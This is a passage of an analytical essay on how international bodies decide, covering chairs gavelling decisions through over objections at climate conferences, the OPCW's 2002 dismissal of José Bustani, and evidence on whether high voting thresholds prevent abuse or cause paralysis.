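Even a large bloc can give one participant a veto. Under the Montreal Protocol, the EU's 27 members have more than half of the industrial bloc's 49 votes and normally take a common position. If they vote together, they can block any adjustment. The United States, Japan, Russia, Britain and Canada together cannot block an adjustment that the EU and most developing countries support. The United States had more power under the 1987 consumption rule, when it could have joined the Europeans or a few other large consumers to block an adjustment.

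## Consensus declared by the chair over an objection

In a body that works by consensus, any member can stop a text by objecting, but only if the chair notices the objection and accepts that it counts. At several UN environmental conferences, the chair has brought down the gavel while a delegation was still protesting or asking to speak.

### What counts as consensus

For the Council of the International Seabed Authority, consensus means "the absence of any formal objection", according to the text of the Law of the Sea Convention posted by La'o Hamutuk, a research group in Timor-Leste. The Council's president must determine within 14 days of receiving a proposal whether any member would object, so he can hardly claim to have missed an objection. If a member would object, he has three days to set up a conciliation committee of up to nine Council members. The committee then has 14 days to find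 a text that everyone can accept or to report the grounds of the opposition.

Under a footnote to the WTO's founding agreement, a WTO body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so an absent member cannot block a decision. The rules of procedure could add notice periods or a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline, but they could not change this definition, as South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) points out.

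The UN has no official definition of consensus. The secretariat of its trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2007), collected the opinions UN lawyers had given over the years, which treat the absence of a formal objection as the test. A delegation can put reservations on record without preventing adoption, and one that says nothing counts as having taken part in the consensus. But if a single delegation objects to the decision itself or asks for a vote, the body must vote, even if all the others would rather not.

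Holding a vote after an objection protects both sides, because the objector is heard and the majority can then outvote it. But this requires a voting rule, and the UN climate talks have none for ordinary decisions.

### Why the climate talks cannot vote

The UN climate convention of 1992 required its Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting of all members, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat's draft included rule 42, an ordinary provision for a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Depledge (2024) recounts in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters rejected it before the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995. They expected that meeting to launch talks on a stronger treaty and wanted to be able to block them. American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry openly passed them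 notes during sessions, until the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

Rich countries were also an obstacle. Most delegations were ready to let financial decisions pass with a majority of donors and a majority of recipients, but the United States and some EU countries insisted on consensus. The oil exporters then proposed a three-quarters vote for all decisions, including financial ones, knowing that donors would never accept it.

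The parties have applied the draft rules ever since, except for rule 42. They can vote on points of procedure and the election of officers, and can amend the climate treaties by a three-quarters majority, but an ordinary decision needs consensus. If there is none, the item normally moves to the next session's agenda and the draft lapses.

In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using the amendment procedure to write a voting rule into the convention. The oil exporters could not have blocked the amendment alone, but it never won enough support. Many other governments apparently value their veto too, or at least do not want to be outvoted.

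### Copenhagen and Cancún

When the convention was adopted, its negotiating chair, Jean Ripert, gavelled the text through while oil exporters and Malaysia were asking for the floor. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, did the same in Berlin in 1995 with the mandate for what became the Kyoto Protocol. *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*, a 2013 legal commentary, cites both as cases in which opposition was imminent but not yet expressed.

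In Copenhagen in December 2009, a group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, negotiated an accord and brought it to the plenary on the last night. Six countries, among them Bolivia, Tuvalu and Venezuela, objected. The presidency did not declare consensus, and the conference only took note of the accord, so it never became a COP decision.

Much of the Copenhagen Accord's content came back a year later in Cancún, this time with Bolivia as the only objector. Third World Resurgence reported that Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, opposed both draft decisions at the informal plenary, in the working groups and again in the final plenaries. He held that consensus required the absence of explicit objection and suggested taking note of the texts, as in Copenhagen. In her notes from the talks, *CMP meeting suspended and on to COP*, Canadian Green leader Elizabeth May wrote that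 the American delegate replied that practice had been "closer to general agreement rather than consensus". The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, said that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one delegation a veto, and gavelled both decisions through.

Other developing countries also had concerns about the texts but went along with them, according to Third World Network, a research group based in Malaysia. Bolivia said it would go to the International Court of Justice, but no case followed. Governments have since treated the Cancún decisions, including the one that set up the Green Climate Fund, as valid.

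### Doha and the lost session of 2013

In Doha in December 2012, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol were to adopt an amendment setting a second round of emission targets. Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, opposed new limits on using surplus emission allowances from the first round and asked for the floor. The president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, ignored the request and gavelled the amendment through.

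Al-Attiyah did not need to declare consensus. An amendment can pass with three-quarters of the votes, so three no votes would not have blocked it. A vote would have taken time and broken with custom, but Russia would have had no procedural complaint.

Russia retaliated the following June in Bonn, where the COP's subsidiary bodies prepare its decisions. It demanded an agenda item on how the climate talks take decisions, and the dispute took up the entire session of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation. At one point the G77 and China, the main group of developing countries, asked the chair to let substantive work begin. He ruled that the speeches should continue. The group challenged his ruling, and he called for a show of hands. Most delegations abstained, and the ruling stood. Depledge suspects that many did not know what to do, because votes are so rare. The official report does not mention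 the vote. Russia's item went onto the COP's agenda that autumn, and consultations on it have produced little since.

A few months earlier, in March 2013, the president of the UN conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in New York had handled the same problem differently. The conference's rules required consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Mexico proposed adopting it anyway, arguing that the UN had no established definition of consensus, and Japan, Nigeria and several Latin American countries agreed. Russia called this "a manipulation of consensus". The president then ruled that one state could block the treaty and that he took Russia to be doing so. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which could decide by vote.

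### Montreal, Baku and Belém

In December 2022, governments met in Montreal to adopt a global framework for protecting nature. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, dissatisfied with the funding, said it could not support the deal. Minutes later, the meeting's Chinese president, Huang Runqiu, declared the deal adopted, according to CNBC Africa's *African objections mar passage of U.N. global nature deal*.

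Cameroon and Uganda protested too, and Uganda's delegate called the adoption a "coup d'état". The conference's legal adviser replied that the DRC had made comments but no formal objection. The DRC's delegate answered that his statement "was formal opposition", according to Third World Network. The dispute was over by the closing plenary, where the Congolese environment minister, Ève Bazaiba, congratulated the meeting on adopting the framework and asked it to record her country's reservations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 19 December 2022* (2022).

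In Baku in November 2024, the climate conference set a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035. After the chair gavelled the decision through, India's delegate, Chandni Raina, told the plenary that she had asked to speak before it was adopted and called the adoption "stage-managed". Nigeria backed her. The decision stood, but the dispute over money continued in Bonn the following June, when a group of developing countries that includes India delayed the agenda while it demanded talks on rich countries' duty to pay. The next conference, in Belém, agreed to a two-year work programme on climate finance.

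At COP30 in Belém in November 2025, the president, André Corrêa do Lago, missed a point of order from Colombia and gavelled through a side decision on cutting emissions. Colombia wanted stronger action on fossil fuels. Down To Earth's *COP30* reports that Colombia, Panama and Uruguay refused to accept a promise that the report would note their concerns. Corrêa do Lago suspended the session for more than an hour and apologised for what he called an honest mistake, blaming lack of sleep. Russia scolded the objectors for "behaving like children", according to The Straits Times' *Boos, blow-ups and last-minute pause as a chaotic COP30 closes out*. The gavelled decisions stood.

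### Antalya, where the chair accepted the objections

The climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political text. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to the draft, chiefly because it did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Dinakar (2026) reports in *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks* that India and China accepted the draft despite reservations.

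The president, Murat Kurum, opened the plenary by appealing to the looser idea of consensus. He said that nobody had got everything they wanted but everyone could find themselves in the text, and that "the meaning of consensus is this, too". Once delegations objected, he declared that the decisions "have not been adopted", according to allAfrica's *COP31 Fails to Reach Consensus On Antalya Pact*.

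At an earlier plenary that day, Russia alone had blocked a decision on public education and participation in climate policy. Exame's *Desfecho da COP31 fica para domingo* (2026) reports that the presidency sent the decision back to a technical body that does not meet until June 2027. Nobody tried to gavel it through over Russia's objection, as Al-Attiyah had in Doha, perhaps because little depended on the text.

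### Whether the gavel was lawful

Espinosa was right that consensus is not unanimity, but under the UN's legal opinions a chair still cannot disregard a member that objects to the adoption itself. Bolivia objected to the adoption more than once, so by that standard there was no consensus in Cancún.

Custom gives Espinosa's defenders a better argument. The climate convention does not define consensus, and since 1992 the parties have accepted decisions made over protests, so they could say that their practice defines the term. O'Hara, in *Consensus in International Law*, describes consensus as a way of authorising decisions by gesturing towards a widespread but unfixed level of agreement, which fits what happened in Cancún well. But if one objection is too few to block a decision, somebody must decide how many are enough. The 2013 commentary observes that fixing a number turns consensus into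 a voting rule, while leaving it open makes an objection from Russia or America likely to count for more than one from a small state.

Another defence of these decisions is that a state accepts them if it stays silent after the gavel. *Silence in WTO*, by Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki, examines when members' silence has legal effects in the WTO, where a member that is present for a decision and does not object has joined the consensus. This defence works well for Montreal, where the DRC's own minister welcomed the framework, but poorly for Baku, where India protested as soon as it got the floor. The 2013 commentary calls it an abuse of office to deny states the floor so that they cannot object, and adds that a chair who does so presumably knows there is no consensus.

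Courts have not resolved whether a chair may declare consensus over an objection. Most COP decisions create few binding duties, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so an overruled government can usually ignore measures it opposes.

### Remedies and why governments seldom press them

A delegation that expects the chair to declare consensus over its objection can raise a point of order, and the chair must rule on it immediately. Under draft rule 34 of the climate talks, the delegation can appeal the ruling, and the appeal goes straight to a vote. The ruling stands unless a majority of those voting overturn it, which would take 99 votes if 197 states voted.

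One objection should be enough to stop a text, but once the chair has ruled that the objection does not count, the objector needs the support of about half the membership to overturn the ruling. Bolivia would certainly have lost such a vote in Cancún, where the other delegations wanted the agreements, and its defeat would have formally endorsed Espinosa's reading of consensus.

According to Depledge, no climate COP has ever voted on such an appeal, and the few votes have all been in subsidiary or ad hoc bodies. States that rely on their veto have little interest in making votes routine, and chairs can threaten to call one. In 2012 a South African ambassador, Nozipho Mxakato-Diseko, threatened a vote over who would chair the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, and the parties then settled on co-chairs.

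Most overruled governments make a statement for the record, which UN reports customarily give in the dissenter's own words. The statement doesn't undo the decision, but it lets a minister show voters at home that she resisted, and it may help her government argue later that it never agreed to a particular reading of the text. Russia's tactic in 2013 hurt the majority far more, but a government can use it only if it can bear the blame for a wasted session.

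### Whose objections chairs override

Chairs may be readier to override weak states than powerful ones. In Paris in 2015, Laurent Fabius declared the climate agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak. In Katowice in 2018, by contrast, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States blocked the conference from "welcoming" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming.

| Meeting | Who objected or asked to speak | Objection stated before the gavel? | Result |
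|---|---|---|---|
| New York 1992 | Oil exporters, Malaysia | No | Adopted |
| Berlin 1995 | Oil exporters | No | Adopted |
| Copenhagen 2009 | Six countries | Yes | Only noted |
| Cancún 2010 | Bolivia | Yes | Adopted |
| Doha 2012 | Russia, Belarus, Ukraine | No | Adopted |
| New York 2013 (arms trade) | Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia | Yes | Not adopted |
| Paris 2015 | Nicaragua | No | Adopted |
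| Katowice 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia, United States | Yes | Not adopted |
| Montreal 2022 | DRC | Yes | Adopted |
| Baku 2024 | India | No | Adopted |
| Belém 2025 | Colombia | No | Adopted |
| Antalya 2026 | EU, Panama, Marshall Islands and others | Yes | Not adopted |

Isolation explains the results better than weakness does, since most of the overridden objectors had few allies willing to speak up. Chairs overrode Saudi Arabia, Russia and India, while six mostly poor countries blocked an accord that the American and Chinese leaders had negotiated. But the chairs who overrode strong states did so before hearing their objections. Only Bolivia and the DRC were overridden after stating their opposition, and both are poor countries that stood almost alone.

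Twelve cases are too few to prove much, and the list leaves out objections that never reached a plenary. Powerful governments usually get their way earlier, while the text is still being negotiated. In Glasgow in 2021, negotiators changed the "phaseout" of coal to a "phase down" in last-minute talks after China, India and South Africa objected. A small state can object at that stage too, but the drafters have less reason to accommodate it.

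The chair may also have an interest in declaring consensus. A COP president usually comes from the host government, which has spent heavily on the conference and wants an agreement named after its city. This makes consensus an uncertain protection against wrongful action. A small state that an agency accuses of a violation will often be isolated, and the chair might declare that its objection does not count. A powerful state could expect the chair to heed its objection. To give the small state the same protection, drafters could define consensus as the absence of any formal objection, as the Law of the Sea Convention does, and require the chair to ask for objections before every decision.

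Another option is to set the number of objections needed to block a decision. Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* proposes a majority of seven-eighths for the climate talks, or a majority of both developed and developing countries. Dissenters could choose to be listed in a footnote. If all 197 states voted, a seven-eighths majority would require 173 votes in favour, so 25 states could block a text. Bolivia, the DRC, Russia in Doha and the six objectors in Copenhagen would still have lost. The EU, with 27 votes, could still have stopped the Antalya text on its own.

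## The argument that high thresholds prevent abuse

Governments that fear what an agency might do to them often ask for a supermajority rule, partly because a chair can overlook one delegate's objection much more easily than a vote that falls short. They also reason that no clique could gather so many votes for a bad purpose.

### What counts as abuse

A decision is abusive if it uses an agency's powers for a purpose its treaty does not allow, or against someone who has had no fair chance to respond. The main forms are punishing a state without evidence, serving one bloc's interests, using inspections for espionage, enlarging the agency's own mandate, and removing officials who resist pressure.

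Abuse and wrongful action overlap but are different. A board that sanctions an innocent state because a laboratory mixed up two samples has made an honest mistake. A board that pursues violations only when a rival commits them abuses its power, even if it gets every fact right. Iran and its allies accuse the IAEA Board of this kind of abuse.

The claim that a high threshold prevents abuse depends on four premises:

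1. Abuse requires a collective vote.
2. Governments that want to abuse the agency cannot gather a supermajority.
3. The high threshold covers every decision that matters.
4. If the vote falls short and the agency does nothing, nobody suffers serious harm.

If any of the argument's assumptions is false, abuse can occur despite the threshold or even depend on it. In 2002, OPCW members removed the organization's director-general under a two-thirds rule, which was a hard test of the argument.

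### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his term by acclamation, a year early, to run until May 2005. In February 2001 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, wrote to him that the organisation's accomplishments were "very impressive". Within a year the United States was asking Brazil to recall him, and on 28 February 2002 it asked him directly to resign, according to letters in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). He refused, arguing that a director-general elected by all the members could not leave at the request of one.

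In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes and received 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. If the Council had counted only yes and no votes, as the Conference does, 15 would have been enough. The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, which required the support of a third of the members. It had that support by 9 April, when the OPCW (2002) announced the session.

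The Conference voted on 22 April, after the compulsory 24-hour delay. According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002), 48 members voted to dismiss Bustani, seven (Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia) voted against, and 43 abstained. No Latin American country voted to dismiss him, and France was the only EU member that abstained. The OPCW had 145 members at the time, of which 113 attended. Thirteen of the attendees do not appear in the roll call, presumably because they had lost their vote over unpaid dues or missing papers.

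| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result with 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of yes and no votes (the actual rule) | 37 of 55 | Passes |
| Four-fifths of yes and no votes | 44 of 55 | Passes |
| More than half of votes and abstentions | 50 of 98 | Fails |
| More than half of all members | 73 of 145 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of all members | 97 of 145 | Fails |

Whether the threshold applied to votes cast or to the whole membership mattered far more than the fraction required. The motion to dismiss Bustani won 87% of the votes cast but the support of only a third of the membership. In a letter of 2 April, Bustani had warned foreign ministers that an abstention would help the motion, and that governments wishing to keep him would have to vote no. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) reports that a week later his own assistant told reporters that dismissal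 needed two-thirds of the whole membership.

But with attendance that low, a rule based on all members would have made it nearly impossible to dismiss any director-general, including one caught stealing. If all 43 abstaining governments had voted yes, the motion would still have been six votes short of 97.

### The charges, his account and the tribunal

The United States publicly based its case against Bustani on his management. It had circulated a paper with some thirty complaints, and at the special session its representative, Donald Mahley, accused him of disdain for the Council, arbitrary treatment of staff and poor financial control that had reduced inspections. Mahley said he did not intend to "go into great detail". His most specific charge, published in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*, was that on 5 April the United States had received a private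 offer on Bustani's behalf to make an American of its choice deputy director-general, so that the session would be unnecessary. Bustani replied the next day, in a statement circulated by the OPCW, that he knew nothing of any such document and that nobody in the secretariat had prepared one.

Bustani answered the financial accusations by saying that members had approved budgets too small for the work and then paid late, and that the United States owed €1.6 million. The auditors had found no mismanagement, and successive Americans, nominated by their own government, had run the OPCW's finances since 1993. Bustani offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but the United States declined.

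Bustani thought his real offence was independence. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he said he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country and had tried to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. George Monbiot, a British journalist, argued that removing him would close a peaceful way of dealing with Iraq's weapons while Washington was planning a war. A State Department official called the idea that Bustani stood in the way of an invasion "silly". In an interview with Mother Jones (2002), Bustani attributed the change in Washington's attitude to a few hawkish officials, above all John Bolton.

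Independent observers only partly took his side. Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a verification research centre in London, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but also criticised the organisation's management and transparency. Douglas Scott of the Markland Group, a Canadian disarmament organisation, found no legal ground for dismissal among the thirty complaints. He traced about a quarter of them to an inadequate budget, for which he largely blamed the United States.

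Bustani took the OPCW to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The OPCW replied that the dismissal was a political decision that no tribunal could review. The judges disagreed in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, holding that ending an official's term early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political.

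The tribunal found that the members had convened the session correctly and that the Conference had broad powers. But it also found that the stated reasons for dismissing Bustani were "extremely vague" and that he had had no chance to defend himself before an independent and impartial body. The judges held that officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change if members could dismiss an agency's head at will. They set the decision aside and awarded him his pay up to May 2005, less what he had already received, and €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million but had not asked for his job back. Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had held it for a year.

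The tribunal found the dismissal unlawful and saw no need to rule on Bustani's claim that the Conference had misused its authority under American pressure. The judgment also does not clearly open an agency's other political decisions to review, because a director-general is an employee as well as a political figure, according to *Casenote*, a commentary on the case. The dismissal still fits the definition of abuse, since it punished an official without a fair hearing, and Washington's stated motives are harder to accept because it refused an inquiry.

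### Abuse that needs no vote

Some forms of abuse never come before the members at all.

| Form of abuse | Does it need a vote? |
|---|---|
| Punishing a state without evidence | Yes, for a finding, a suspension or a referral |
| Serving one bloc's interests | Sometimes, but a bloc can also use money, appointments and delay |
| Using inspections for espionage | No |
| Enlarging the agency's mandate | Yes for a new task, no for a generous reading of an old one |
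| Removing officials who resist | Yes for the director-general, usually no for other staff |

Espionage is the clearest example. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for disarming Iraq, to listen in on Iraqi military communications. No member state had voted for this. At the OPCW, Bustani said that soon after his election one member had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. He refused, but a more obliging director-general could have agreed without asking the Council. He also objected to a draft that would have taken inspection planning away from the secretariat, because members that influenced the choice of sites might be able to predict when inspectors would come.

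Heads of agencies can also abuse their own staff. In 2018 the ILO tribunal ruled against Benoît Battistelli, the outgoing president of the European Patent Office, who had dismissed two leaders of the staff union and downgraded a third official. Kluwer Patent Blog reports that the tribunal ordered the office to reinstate one of the two. According to Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, the tribunal has also ordered the WTO to compensate two deputy directors-general whose contracts Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala ended soon after she took office in 2021. An unlawful dismissal is not always an abuse, and these cases are weak evidence of how the two agencies treated member states. But they show that an official can make serious decisions alone, and a voting threshold has no effect on those. The American complaint that WTO judges created new obligations also concerns people who did not need the members' votes.

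### Paying and pressing for votes

The second premise, that abusers cannot gather a supermajority, assumes that governments vote on what they think of the proposal, but some may vote for money. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, looked for signs of this in foreign aid. Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately, so a country's importance rises and falls on a known schedule. Kuziemko and Werker compared the aid developing countries received during their terms with what the same countries received in other years, using US figures from 1946 to 2001.

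On average, US aid to a country rose by 59% while it was on the Council, and UN development aid rose by 8%. Kuziemko and Werker considered two innocent explanations. A seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country that was becoming more prominent might attract both a seat and more aid. Neither explanation fits well, because aid rose sharply in the year of the election and fell back almost as soon as the term ended. Aid also rose more in years with major diplomatic events. The increase reached 166% in periods when the Council was very active, according to Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes*. Most of the extra UN money came through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

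The study did not examine how the members voted, so the money might have bought general goodwill rather than votes. The votes also may not have been worth buying. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation, based on the voting rules alone, that gives each permanent member 19.6% of the power in the Council and each elected member less than 0.2%.

*Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) covers 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 proposed UN Security Council resolutions between 1946 and 2015. It found that elected members received extra money only if they voted with the United States. Friendly governments got it as American aid, while more distant ones got loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which American voters were less likely to notice. When Bangladesh was on the Council in 1979, for instance, its US aid fell while IMF commitments rose from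 zero to $85 million.

Dreher and colleagues also suggest why a powerful state pays for more votes than it needs. They cite research finding that unanimous resolutions raise American public support for the use of force by 6 to 10 percentage points. If sponsors already buy more than the nine votes required, a somewhat higher threshold would probably not prevent abuse. Money may influence votes even in a much larger electorate. Election to the Security Council requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly, and *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win.

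However, these correlations cannot show how many votes the payments changed, because a donor may reward a government for a vote it would have cast anyway. Not every resolution with a paid supporter was abusive, since many dealt with matters such as peacekeeping. The two studies of Council members also focus on payments by the United States or through organisations it influences, so they provide little evidence about what other powerful states do.

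In the Bustani case the pressure was mainly financial. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and Bustani told the tribunal that Washington had threatened to withhold its contribution if he stayed. The Arms Control Association reported speculation that other governments voted for his removal to protect the organisation's funding. Bustani told the Conference that the United States still owed €6 million for that year and asked whether the OPCW's independence was "this cheap".

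Unlike a bribe, a threat of this kind doesn't become more expensive as the threshold rises, because the sponsor makes it once, to everyone. Carrying it out also saves the sponsor money. Brazilian newspapers also alleged that Washington had offered to pay other members' overdue contributions in return for their votes. A State Department official said there was "absolutely nothing" to it. Some members reportedly paid their arrears in the last days or hours before the ballot, which allowed them to vote, but nobody has shown where the money came from.

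### Decisions outside the threshold

A high threshold in one body does little to prevent abuse if another body can take the same decision more easily. The motion against Bustani failed in the Council because 24 of the 41 members did not support it. A month later the Conference, a larger body, dismissed him with the support of a smaller share of its members. The OPCW argued before the tribunal that the two proposals were different, because the Council had only invited him to resign while the Conference ended his contract. The distinction is correct in law but would have made little practical difference to him.

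The states that removed OPCW Director-General José Bustani in 2002 did so at a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, and the states behind the OPCW's new investigators used the same route in 2018. Closing that route would have protected Bustani but left the OPCW without those investigators. Members can also put pressure on an agency without an international vote, for example by paying their dues late or recalling a national on its staff. The United States tried both against Bustani before it tried a vote.

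### Abuse by blocking

The fourth premise is that doing nothing is safe. But a failed vote isn't necessarily neutral, because members can block a decision as deliberately as they can pass one. A government that votes to protect an ally it knows has broken the treaty serves its bloc at the expense of whoever the violation endangers. The higher the threshold, the fewer such governments are needed to block action. FDD (2021) notes that an accused state at the OPCW can ignore its obligations and keep inspectors out. If the members then refer the matter to the Security Council, Russia or China can veto any response.

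Blocking a decision can also help a state justify a later abuse. Bustani wrote that in the spring of 2001 the United States alone had stopped the Council from giving the secretariat assurances of funding. By his count, members took five decisions at one Council session and deferred 27. The shortage of money reduced the number of inspections, and the United States then cited the reduction as a reason to dismiss him. Mahley admitted that the financial difficulties were not all Bustani's fault but said that overspending and poor management had made them much worse. If Bustani's account is right, the Council's failure to act contributed to the problems used to justify his dismissal.

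The danger of doing nothing varies from case to case. Washington said the Convention's survival depended on removing Bustani at once, but Mahley gave few details to support this, and members could have ordered an inquiry and voted again after seeing its findings. Leaving the Syrian attacks without an investigator was more dangerous, because attackers have less reason to stop if nobody names them.

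### What the defenders can answer

Supporters of high thresholds can argue that they make an agency harder to capture, even if they don't make abuse impossible. On the fifteen-member board from the earlier calculations, a false accusation attracts 4.5 votes on average, so a false finding would require buying three or four more votes at a threshold of eight and seven or eight more at a threshold of twelve. The Council vote of 2002 supports this argument, because Washington was 11 votes short and found it easier to change forums than to win them.

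Defenders of high thresholds can also say that they force sponsors to produce evidence. Mahley could decline to give details because he didn't need the 43 governments that abstained. If abstentions had counted as no votes, Washington would have had to persuade some of those governments, and they might have asked for the independent inquiry first. The argument is good when undecided governments want to know the facts, but weaker when sponsors can win them over with money or a shared but mistaken dossier.

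The defenders' most persuasive reply is that counting abstentions when calculating the majority lets weaker states protect someone without openly defying a powerful sponsor. A small country that depends on American aid may not dare to vote against the United States, but it can often abstain. Most of the governments that abstained on Bustani were from Africa, Asia or Latin America, and the motion would have failed if 18 of them had voted no. But the same rule lets governments quietly shield a guilty ally, and poor countries' votes are the easiest for a donor to buy.

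### Where the argument holds

The argument assumes that abuse requires a vote. This is true of decisions against a named state, such as a finding of breach or a suspension, and of the removal of an agency's head, but not of espionage, the treatment of staff or gradual changes in how officials read their mandate. The argument also assumes that an abusive proposal is unlikely to win a supermajority. This is fairly safe in a large and varied body that calculates the majority from all its members, but not where many members abstain or one of them pays a large part of the budget. A third assumption is that the same decision cannot be taken by another body with a lower threshold, which drafters can ensure by requiring the same majority in every body that may take it. Finally, the argument assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is true only when the matter can wait.

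High thresholds are best suited to punishments that would do lasting harm if mistaken but can be delayed with little harm. They are a poor safeguard for budgets, where a few members can use them to deny the agency the funding it needs, or for access to a site where a violation may be under way.

High thresholds may not be the best protection against abuse, even for the decisions they suit. The ILO tribunal objected that Bustani had had no hearing before an independent and impartial body, not that too few members had voted against him. It would presumably have objected even if all 145 members had voted to dismiss him.

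## The argument that high thresholds cause paralysis

Critics of high thresholds worry more about an agency that cannot act than about one that acts wrongly. They argue that members must vote before an agency can respond to an emergency, that a higher threshold delays or prevents a decision, and that a blocked majority has no other way to act. The Security Council's failures to respond to wars make this argument persuasive. However, agencies can respond to many emergencies without a vote, blocked majorities have often found other ways to act, and researchers have struggled to measure the effect of the voting rule itself.

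### Emergencies that do not wait for a vote

Some agencies can respond to an emergency without a vote of their members. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the director-general declares an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. The WHO has still been slow at times. It learned of the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but declared an emergency only on 8 August, when the disease had killed more than 900 people. In January 2020 the experts disagreed about the new coronavirus, and the director-general waited another week to declare an emergency.

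*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* models how long an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out, using the Ebola outbreak as an illustration. A voting threshold directly affects only the second stage. At the OPCW, the team investigating the Syrian attacks took 22 months to issue its first report, and the Executive Council voted on its findings three months later.

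Drafters can also exempt urgent decisions from the high threshold. The IMF's executive board approves loans by a simple majority of the weighted votes cast, and in May 2010 it approved €30 billion for Greece a week after negotiators agreed on the terms. The 85% rule, which gives the United States its veto, covers decisions such as changes to members' quotas and to the IMF's founding treaty.

The critics' argument is stronger for measures against a named state. Governments rarely let a single official impose sanctions or authorise force, so the members have to vote, and the threshold can determine whether anything happens.

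### Whether organisations decide more when members give up the veto

The broadest evidence comes from Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*. They counted the yearly decisions of the main body of each of 30 organisations, half global and half regional, from 1980 to 2011. Because the totals ranged from hundreds a year in the EU to about a dozen in the International Whaling Commission, they compared each organisation with its own past. A short-term index compared each year's output with the previous three years, and a long-term index compared it with the average of all earlier years. They then related both indexes to a score for how far members had given up their vetoes, with simple majority voting scoring highest and consensus lowest.

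Organisations whose members gave up more of their veto power produced more decisions in the long run. Raising the score for giving up vetoes from 0.12 to 0.37, roughly from the lowest quarter of the sample to the highest, was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term output index. After the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in the EU, the index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, between 2010 and 2011, compared with the model's prediction of 0.05. There was no general gain in the short run, and output tended to fall when an organisation used to consensus introduced some voting, as the Arab Maghreb Union did in 1991.

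The long-run result holds in most of their checks. It loses statistical significance if the model leaves out either the events of particular years or the fixed differences between organisations. They have good reasons for including both, but an effect that depends on such choices is probably modest.

The count also weights all decisions equally, so a resolution that renews a working group adds as much as one that orders sanctions. Nobody measured how long either took. Because the score combines the rules of several bodies and several stages of decision, it cannot show what an agency loses by moving from a simple majority to two-thirds, which is the choice treaty drafters usually face.

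Governments also do not assign voting rules at random, which makes it hard to tell how much delay a high threshold causes. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) theorise that members' willingness to give up the veto depends on how many subjects an organisation covers and how many members it has. The EU's governments accepted majority voting for the single market, which they had already agreed to build, but kept the veto in foreign policy, where they disagreed most. Comparing the two areas would therefore overstate the delay caused by the veto, because the disagreements caused some of it. Sommerer and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this error by following each organisation over time, but governments' wish to do more together could still explain both the new voting rule and the extra decisions.

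Governments do not behave as though consensus paralysed them. Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making. She argues that consensus makes decisions more opaque. If so, members may accept some delay because consensus hides who gave way to whom.

### How quickly regional organisations send peace missions

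Hardt (2013), in *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, measured how quickly 70 peace operations got under way between 1991 and 2009. She counted the months from a host government's or the UN Security Council's request for a mission to the start of its work on the ground.

| Organisation | Average months from request to start |
|---|---|
| African Union (AU) | 3.84 |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | 4.28 |
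| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 4.49 |
| European Union (EU) | 6.17 |

The EU was the slowest of the four organizations, even though it was the richest. Hardt interviewed 50 ambassadors to find out why, and concluded that personal trust among them explained the difference in speed. About 91% told her that friendships with other ambassadors mattered significantly to their decisions, and 85% said their most important negotiations took place informally. EU ambassadors met formally every other day and had little wish to see one another in the evening, while AU ambassadors met formally twice a month and talked far more outside those meetings.

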